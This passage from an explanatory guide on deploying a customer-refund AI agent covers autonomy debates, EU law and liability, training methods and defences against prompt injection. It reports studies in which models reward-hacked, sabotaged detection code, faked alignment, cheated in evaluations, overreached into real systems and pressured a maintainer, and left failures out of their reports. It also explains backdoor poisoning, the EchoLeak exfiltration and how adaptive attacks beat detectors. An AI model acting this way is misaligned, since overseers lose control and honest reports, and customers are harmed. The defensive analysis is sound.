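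A cap over a shorter period can reduce the worst-case loss further. If refunds arrive evenly over ten hours, they total $1,600 in an ordinary hour, and an hourly cap of $2,500 leaves room for a busy one. A takeover that someone stops within an hour could fall across two clock hours, so it would cost at most $5,000. A tight cap makes genuine customers wait on an unusual day, such as the one after a product recall.

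*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements only as agents demonstrate reliability. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, which the shop can count, but it works less well for attacks, because six months of correct refunds to honest customers reveal little about how the agent would respond to a competent fraudster. A good record is therefore a better reason to raise the $50 approval threshold than to raise the daily cap.

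### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed research and product marketing and considered how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that both benefits and risks grow for some values, such as efficiency, but that mainly the risks grow for privacy, safety and security.

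They object to the highest level because developers no longer control which code the agent can use. At the lower levels, developers do control this, so they can block dangerous actions in advance, for example by preventing communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may act dangerously in ways that nobody foresaw, and could override the controls meant to stop it. They found no clear benefit that would justify this risk, and favour semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

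The analysis is a reasoned judgement about each value and does not measure how often agents cause harm. Its conclusion is also stronger than those of some other papers that oppose full autonomy. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) opposes deploying fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings at this stage of development, but leaves open what should happen when the technology improves.

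Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two exceptions. The first is when the information is too complex for the user to understand, so human intervention may make the result worse. The second is when the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its mistakes cannot affect the outside world. The second exception is more convincing because the builder can test whether the environment is closed. The first requires evidence that the agent does better alone, including in rare cases where a person might have prevented a disaster.

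Other supporters of full autonomy expect it to come with artificial general intelligence, which they hope will help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even such a system should remain under some human control. The benefits would come from the system's capability, and as Feng and colleagues argue, a highly capable agent can still operate at a low level of autonomy.

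A more damaging reply is that human control may exist only on paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a human in the loop often impractical, because decisions can come too fast and people tend to trust automated systems too much. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), two of whom co-wrote the 2025 paper, argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of AI weakens the attention and skills that supervisors need. They draw on decades of research into automation, though some of their evidence on AI agents is early or comes from users' own reports. They still want people in charge, and propose interfaces that make supervisors think, rotation between tasks, and practice that maintains their skills.

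These replies weaken the case for relying on approval more than they weaken the case for limits. A tired clerk may approve a forged refund, but the payment code will still block any payment over $200. Whether an agent counts as fully autonomous also depends on the definition. Without a clerk, the refund agent would be at level 5 on Feng's scale, but it would not be fully autonomous in Mitchell's sense because it cannot write and run code. A coding agent in a sealed sandbox does write and run code, but it stays within its predefined constraints. The 2025 argument is most persuasive against an agent that can change its own limits, and the shop doesn't need one.

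### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems by their use and has no separate category for agents. According to Syed and colleagues, an agent's treatment depends on its intended purpose, what it does, the field it works in, and whether a company is its provider or its deployer (the organisation that puts it to use). The strictest duties that most businesses will meet apply to "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists high-risk areas that include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The shop's agent does not appear to fall within these areas when it handles ordinary kettle refunds, but it might if the shop used it to decide which customers could buy on credit.

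Keeping a person involved does not change an agent's risk classification. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, so a credit agent that waits for a person's approval is still high-risk. The guidelines are not legally binding, but in *Classification of high risk AI systems*, the law firm PLMJ expects supervisory authorities to take them into account.

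Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The transparency rules were not postponed. Syed and colleagues read the Commission's July 2026 guidelines as covering agents that correspond with people while doing another job. On that reading, the shop already has to make sure its customers know they are dealing with a machine. Data protection law also applies, whatever the agent's risk class.

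*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The shop's failure table already contains part of this inventory. The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

Outside the EU, much of the general guidance is voluntary. The table is based mainly on the review by Syed and colleagues, which describes the situation as of August 2026.

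| Instrument | Status | Does it bind a company that builds or uses an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended | In force, with high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, according to the company's role and the agent's use |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Due in national law by 9 December 2026 | Yes, through national law |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Proposal withdrawn in October 2025 | No |
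| US Executive Order 14179 and AI Action Plan | Issued in 2025 | No direct duties, as they set policy for federal agencies |
| US NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Published in 2023 | No, voluntary |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance frameworks of 2020 and 2024 | Published guidance | No, voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in an organisation | Published in 2023 | No, unless a contract requires it |

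A voluntary framework does not exempt anyone from the law. US regulators for finance, health and consumer protection continue to issue guidance on AI in their fields.

### Who pays when the agent causes harm

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Anyone harmed by a defective product can seek compensation without proving fault. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Syed and colleagues expect disputes over what counts as a defect in complex, adaptive systems.

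Suppose a customer keeps using a heater because the refund agent said there was no need to return it, and the heater starts a fire. The customer may bring a claim against the heater's manufacturer, but may also blame the companies behind the advice. The model developer could say that it supplied a general-purpose model and never saw the shop's policy. The company that built the agent could say that the policy didn't mention burning smells. The shop could say that it bought the agent to read complaints. It is unclear which of them supplied a defective product, or whether the defect lay in the combination of model, agent and policy.

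The AI Liability Directive was meant to cover civil claims over AI, but the Commission withdrew the proposal after concluding that Parliament and Council were unlikely to agree. Syed and colleagues say this leaves such claims to the Product Liability Directive, national law on civil wrongs and the AI Act's requirements. The AI Act divides regulatory duties between model providers, system providers and deployers, but this does not settle how those companies should split the compensation owed to a customer.

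A deployer that repurposes an AI system for a high-risk use becomes its provider under Article 25 of the Act and takes on the provider's obligations, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy. A manager who lets the refund agent start assessing credit could therefore make the shop a provider without anyone writing new code.

The shop can settle some of this before it builds or buys anything. Syed and colleagues record in their clinical-notes example that the hospital sets the conditions of use and the supplier does only what its contract specifies. The shop should likewise record who sets the caps, who handles safety complaints and who can switch the agent off at night. Its contract with the builder should also specify who bears the loss if the payment code fails to enforce the $200 limit, and who must tell whom when the model behind the agent changes.

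## Choosing and training the underlying model

The shop will almost certainly buy its model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It can compare models and write instructions for the one it chooses, but it cannot retrain that model. The shop still needs to know roughly how training works, because training affects how often a model attempts something it shouldn't, and much of a developer's safety evidence is about the results of training.

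### What each kind of training adds

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. This makes it knowledgeable and fluent but does little to make it follow a shop's rules, so developers train it further to shape its behaviour.

One method trains the language model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Syed and colleagues consider this the method with the strongest record for current language models. They also warn that a reward model trained on short exchanges may misjudge long tasks, and that it absorbs the biases of the people who made the comparisons. A related method, Constitutional AI, needs fewer human judgements because the model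 learns to criticise and revise its own answers against written principles.

In reinforcement learning on agent tasks, the model attempts whole tasks with tools, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. Qi and colleagues define the objective as maximising the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward therefore has to reflect everything the developer cares about. If the refund agent's only reward were one point for closing a case, it would earn that point for closing the case of the heater that smells of burning, and a fire a month later would not change the score.

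A developer can train an agent on records of past cases instead of having it learn by trial and error on real customers. Qi and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way may behave unpredictably when its work differs even slightly from the records. For example, an agent trained on a year of kettle claims would be poorly prepared for claims about heaters.

Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source. They build examples in which two instructions conflict and reward the model for following the one with more authority. The shop's policy would then outrank a customer's email, and a "finance notice" inside the email would have no authority. Syed and colleagues report that this reduces prompt injection but doesn't eliminate it, and that researchers have tested it mainly on models outside deployed agents. Ranking also does nothing about false statements, such as a customer's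 lie about a cracked kettle, because they contain no instruction for the agent to reject.

In adversarial training, developers collect prompts that made the model misbehave, train it to respond better, and then look for new prompts that cause misbehavior. OpenAI says it retests GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) from earlier rounds and uses automated attackers to find others. Success against known attacks is weaker evidence that a model will resist attacks nobody has tried.

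All this training makes violations less likely but does not rule them out. Suppose a well-trained model respects the $200 limit in 9,999 refunds out of 10,000. At 400 refunds a day, it would still break the limit about once every 25 days if training were the only safeguard. The payment code, if correct, blocks every attempt to exceed the limit.

### Learning the wrong goal

Specification gaming means doing well on the measure of success while defeating its purpose. If a developer trains the refund agent with a reward for every customer who doesn't write again within 48 hours, the agent could learn to reply that a manager will phone within three days. The customer waits for the call, so the agent earns the reward even though nobody is going to phone and the claim isn't settled.

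Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the measure is right for every training case. The model learns a different goal that earns the same reward in training, and pursues it when conditions change. Suppose every valid claim in the training data came with a photograph, and no invalid claim did. "Pay valid claims" and "pay claims with photographs" would then earn the same reward. After launch, an agent that had learned the second goal would pay a fraudster who attached a picture from the internet and refuse an honest customer who sent none.

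A better reward would fix the false promise of a phone call. The photograph problem needs more varied training cases, or a tester who thinks to submit a genuine claim without a picture. The shop can run that test itself. The shop could also cause its own specification problem without training anything. For example, if it instructs the agent to settle 90% of claims without a clerk, the agent may hold back claims that a clerk ought to see.

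### Rewarding the appearance of success

Syed and colleagues note that training on feedback may reward "the *appearance of correctness*" when the task has failed. Suppose a grader reads only the refund agent's closing message. In one training case, the payment goes through and the agent writes that it has sent the refund. In another, the payment company returns an error, but the agent writes the same thing. Both messages get full marks, while an honest report of the failure would get a lower mark. Over many cases, training makes the agent more likely to claim it has sent a refund when it hasn't. A grader that checked the payment record would remove the incentive.

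Some developers also score intermediate steps with process reward models. According to Syed and colleagues, the evidence for these models comes mostly from mathematics, where a grader can check each step. It does not show that the models would detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* examined whether learning to do this has wider effects. The researchers took a model trained only to predict text, gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tests, and trained it on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and then behaved badly in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the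 code 12% of the time. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear better aligned than it was.

Preference training on ordinary chat prompts then improved the model's conduct in conversation, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks. One remedy was to state in the training prompt that the shortcuts were acceptable in that setting. The model kept cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The 12% figure is not an estimate for any model on sale, because the researchers supplied the methods of cheating and selected the vulnerable tasks. It is less useful to a buyer than the finding that good behaviour in chat was poor evidence of good behaviour with tools.

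The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers hacking exercises in which models searched online for answers, attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the solution. Every model tested sometimes tried to cheat in one of these ways. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong in less than half of cases. A shop therefore can't learn much by asking its agent whether it followed the policy. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and the rate of cheating, which it takes as a sign that the details of training matter. If so, a shop can benefit from comparing models before choosing one.

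### Overreach without an attacker

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions, across 10 runs, in which agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

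Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These proportions are a weak basis for comparing the models. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

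The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and some they could not, but OpenAI points out that the instructions did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Agents also overreached in runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. None broke out of the sandbox, the isolated computing environment AISI put them in, as Scientific American also reported.

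Anthropic found four incidents in earlier hacking tests of its own models. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet, which makes it harder to say that they knowingly exceeded their authority. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and Claude found no other case as serious. This suggests such behaviour is rare, although Anthropic relied on its own model to look for it.

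AISI next tested this behaviour in 100 simulated scenarios (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). In each, an agent had repeatedly failed a difficult hacking exercise and internet access appeared to have been left on. Other language models simulated the responses of every website, program and person, so nothing outside the simulation could be harmed. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 did so in none of its runs, though the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios.

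The article's title does not distinguish between two results. The 29.2% comes from runs in which the instructions listed the permitted networks without expressly forbidding everything else. The researchers then added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had produced the most overreach. This reduced attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, but the model still broke a clear rule in about 8% of runs.

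In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. Many agents run on scaffolds that send such replies to keep the work moving. If the refund agent asks at midnight whether it may pay $190, the scaffold should hold the case until a clerk answers.

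These percentages do not estimate overreach in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to draw out the behaviour and the cyber classifiers were again off. Souly and colleagues also think the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But some runs reached their limit before the agent could finish an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

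OpenAI found a similar problem in its own tests, and in September 2026 it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done, as quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI gave no failure rates in that account. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

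A shop faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose it owes a customer $240, but its payment code rejects any refund over $200. A persistent agent might pay $200 and then another $40. If the code checked each payment separately, it would allow both, and the agent would have got round the limit with no attacker involved. The shop should cap the total refunded on each order. It might also prefer a model that gives up sooner and passes the case to a clerk, even if that model settles fewer claims.

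### Poisoned training data and backdoors

Someone who can place documents in a model's training data may be able to give it a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Syed and colleagues cite experiments on shopping and tool-using agents in which the trigger worked whether it appeared in the user's request or in something the agent encountered during the task. For the refund agent, the trigger could be a phrase in an email or a product description.

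Poisoning a model takes surprisingly few documents. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned documents needed was therefore roughly constant, whereas many people had assumed it would grow in proportion to the training data. AISI concluded that such attacks may be easier than previously believed.

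The experiment did not establish that 250 documents would be enough to make a model pay a fraudster only when a phrase appears, which is much more complicated than producing gibberish. The largest commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. A buyer cannot inspect the training data, but it can ask the developer where the data came from and how the developer screens them. It can also rely on limits that apply whatever the model has learned, such as the $200 cap in the payment code.

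The shop has more control if it pays a supplier to fine-tune a model (train it further) on the shop's own records. Customers wrote most of those records, and 250 emails is only a quarter of what the shop receives in a day. Before training, someone should check the records for repeated phrases and for refunds that staff later found to be fraudulent.

### Reading a system card

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests, safeguards and known weaknesses. Most of its results are self-reported, meaning that the developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides how to present the results, but they can still be candid and useful. An outside test such as AISI's is more independent, although it may depend on special access from the developer and use a configuration that no customer can buy.

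Two sound tests can seem to disagree. OpenAI says in its system card that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and describes a simulation based on internal work with Codex. AISI found far more overreach in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be correct, because AISI removed a safeguard and used difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed. Neither test involved refund requests. For each claim in a system card, the shop should therefore find out what the task was, which tools the model had, which safeguards were on and who ran the test.

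The table covers subjects that a card is likely to include.

| Subject in the card | Bearing on the refund agent | What the shop should rerun when the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within authorised scope | High, because the agent can pay money | Block a refund and see whether the agent stops, asks or finds another route |
| Accurate reports of its work | High, because customers and clerks rely on its messages | Make the payment tool fail, then compare the agent's messages with the payment record |
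| Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection | High, because strangers write much of its context | Repeat all the shop's attack emails, including those the old model resisted |
| Signs that the model recognises tests | Indirect, because they weaken the other results | Make the test cases resemble real mail |
| Hacking skill | Low while the agent cannot run code or use the open internet | Confirm that nobody has added tools that would allow either |
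| Knowledge of biological and chemical weapons | Very low | Nothing |

A newer version can be worse at what matters to a particular buyer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the new model's system card, which reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests but says the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. The card also reports that OpenAI found the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted when it refuses high-risk requests. A shop that looked only at the overall result might miss the model's greater tendency to leave out obstacles, and its customers could start receiving confirmations of refunds that had failed.

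The shop should therefore ask its supplier for a fixed model version and notice of any replacement. It can then run the old and new versions several times on the same cases and compare them one behaviour at a time. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the shop has finished testing, the shop can send every refund to a clerk for approval until the new version passes.

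## Keeping hostile text from steering the agent

Strangers will write much of what the shop's agent reads, whichever model the shop buys. The shop cannot keep that text out, because the agent's job is to read customers' email.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a database command into the name field of a web form, and a carelessly written program would run it. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command. Language models have no such separation, because the whole context reaches them as one stream of text. Developers mark where the instructions end and an outside document begins, and train the model to follow the marks, but nothing guarantees that it will. Syed and colleagues trace prompt injection to this weakness.

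Suppose the forged finance notice appears below a complaint about a late parcel and states that such complaints need a $200 payment before anyone can close them.

1. The scaffold adds the whole email to the context, after the refund policy and the list of tools.
2. The model works out the next step in settling the claim, and the notice appears to supply one.
3. The model writes a tool call to pay $200. The call is correctly formed and within the cap, so the scaffold makes the payment.
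4. The model sends a polite reply and writes a closing message that the claim is settled.

A clerk who reads only an agent's final messages will miss an attack that those messages conceal. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat this concealment as part of the threat in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In the competition they ran, most attacks counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

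### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. Qi and colleagues call the flaw, known as EchoLeak, "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open or approve anything.

An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with confidential material. The instructions could lead the model to put some of that material into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser contacted the address automatically, as it would to load a picture, sending the data to the outsider. Microsoft had separate filters for injected instructions and outside links, but the researchers got past both. Microsoft patched the service and said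 no customers were affected.

Copilot could send data out without a tool for doing so, just by displaying an answer. A list of an agent's possible actions should therefore include whatever its output triggers in other software. Google now uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which addresses its Gemini agent can open or pass information to. The reason, according to Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, is that no detector catches every injection. The refund agent's reply tool could likewise use a fixed rule to remove outside links and images from every message.

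### Hostile text on a screen

Anything on the screen can carry an instruction to an agent that works from screenshots. Dziemian and colleagues built scenarios for such agents in which the hostile text appeared in places like sidebars and advertisements. When a scaffold fetches an order record, the customer's text is in a known field, but a screenshot puts the customer's words and the shop's own buttons in one picture, which makes it harder to track who wrote what.

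In tests, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, resisted attacks far better when coding than when operating a screen. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against the model failed in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a screen with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

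Anthropic's later results are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real browsing, that result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. The refund agent should trust a note visible in a customer's photograph no more than the email it came with.

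### What the attack success rates mean

The first benchmarks for agents date from 2024. InjecAgent tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases. Syed and colleagues report that attacks on one GPT-4 agent succeeded in about a quarter of cases. AgentDojo simulates office, travel, banking and messaging work, and pairs ordinary tasks with hostile ones. Its original attacks don't change, and developers soon had defences that beat them. Resisting those attacks is therefore now weak evidence of security, but researchers still use AgentDojo's tasks to measure how much work an agent completes with a defence in place.

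People are better at finding new attacks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, adapting their attacks to the models' responses, and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers had not run out of ideas when the contest ended. Some strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on several model families, so a fraudster could develop an attack elsewhere and reuse it on the shop.

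Unlike a stranger writing to the shop, the participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. They also had only one turn to influence the agent. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of that kind, not an estimate of how often they happen. The security company Gray Swan, which organised the contest, has repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

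Most figures for newer models come from their developers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives a result for its successor.

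| Model | Test | Attempts | Did attackers adapt to this model? | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Probably not | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | Probably not | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | Probably not | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
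| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | Probably not | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own indirect tests | Average per attempt | Unclear | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own indirect tests | Presumably average per attempt | Unclear | 2.87% | Cross |

"Probably not" is based on how Gray Swan builds such benchmarks. Gray Swan saves attacks that people wrote during its contests and reruns them on other models. An attacker who studied Opus 5 itself might do better.

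The success of an attack depends as much on the number of attempts as on the model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would be about 38% and 99%. The lower results suggest that attacks keep failing in some situations however often the attacker tries, but succeed quickly in others. In the competition, only 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded, but many of those attacks were weak first tries.

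Comparing developers is even harder because they choose different tests. VentureBeat found that Anthropic used an outside benchmark and attack program for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI reported an internal evaluation for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's 3.77% and Anthropic's 2.0% are not directly comparable, because the first figure is for a single attempt and the second is for fifteen.

Even a low success rate can let attacks through at the shop. If 10 of its 1,000 daily emails are attacks, one would succeed about every 50 days at a rate of 0.2% per attempt, and about every three days at 3%. These benchmark rates may not apply to refund requests, but a fraudster can send more emails for free.

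### Training the model to resist

A defence that stops almost every attack on a fixed list can still fail against attacks adapted to its design. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of them. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

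Their automated attackers repeatedly propose hostile texts, score how close each came to succeeding, and keep and revise the best ones. In one version, a language model rewrites promising texts over many rounds. In another, reinforcement learning trains the attacking model itself. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes and together beat every challenge. On a subset that both groups attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the people collectively in all of them.

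The simplest defence is to warn the model. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and another technique repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Reminding the model of its task does little good when the harmful action looks like part of that task. One successful attack, much like the forged finance notice, presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

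Training the model on examples of attacks did no better in these tests. Fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of manipulated pictures also failed to protect against new ones.

Collecting more attacks may not solve the problem. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers retrained a small model separately on attacks from two automated tools, one of which had produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. New attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, against 11 of 40 for the other. The researchers think the larger collection mostly reworded the same few tricks. The sample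 is small, but the larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four setups.

The same team then rewarded its attack tool for finding new techniques and trained agents to check whether each action served the user's request. Attackers who revised their texts around 250 times still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The small model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%. Training can improve security without making an agent overcautious, although standard methods sometimes teach a model to give up whenever a document looks suspicious. The developer bears most of the cost, so a shop gets this protection by choosing a well-trained model.

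### Detecting hostile text

A detector is a separate model that reads incoming material and flags likely injections. The shop could add one in an afternoon without changing the agent's own model. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors with an adaptive search, which got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

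A cleverer method, MELON, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the material. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the instruction to make it probably came from the material. The search still succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases, and in 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked.

These tests favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, could see the confidence score after each try. A fraudster who emails the shop sees only whether a refund arrives. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken and did not measure how much effort a real criminal would need. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

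How much a detector disrupts the agent's work depends on what happens to the material it flags. In the experiment that Help Net Security describes, a detector called PromptGuard threw away every document it flagged, and under one attack the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. The shop can instead hold flagged emails for a clerk to review. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate emails, the clerk will have about ten extra emails to check each day.

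### Designs that limit what untrusted text can do

The defences above are all meant to stop the model from being fooled. Another approach is to assume that it will be fooled, and to design the surrounding software so that hostile text cannot determine which action the agent takes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) presents the best-known example, CaMeL. Suppose a manager asks an office assistant to send the March price list to the address in Bob's last email.

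1. A planning model sees only the manager's request and the available tools. It writes a short program: find Bob's last email, extract an address, find the price list, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the email to a second model that has no tools. This model returns a value in the required form, and the planning model never sees the email.
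4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the labels.
5. Before a tool runs, written policies check the labels on its inputs. One policy might let the price list go only to people who already have access to it. If the address fails the check, the interpreter refuses or asks the manager.

Bob's email cannot make the assistant forward the whole mailbox, because the program was complete before any model read the email. This holds however persuasive the hostile text is, provided the interpreter and the policies are correct. The email could still supply a wrong address, and then only the policy in the last step would prevent a leak.

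Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone also has to write the policies and answer the requests for approval. CaMeL cannot prevent a requested summary from being false, and an observer may learn something from which steps the program takes. It is also poorly suited to requests like "do what this email asks", because the steps depend on text that the planning model must not see. *The Attacker Moves Second* did not test CaMeL, and five researchers worked on both papers, so such designs would benefit from more independent testing.

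Microsoft's FIDES also relies on labels, but it lets the agent plan as it goes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES gives each piece of data one label for how far to trust it and another for who may read it. Text based on two documents is untrusted if either document is, and only people who may read both documents may read it. FIDES stores untrusted data outside the model's context, under names that the model can pass to tools. If the model reads any of that data, its context becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as a bank transfer.

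This would stop many useful tasks, so FIDES allows a limited exception. A second model, which has no tools, can read the hidden text but return only yes or no, or one choice from a short list. A policy may let that answer influence an action, because an answer this short leaves an attacker little room for instructions.

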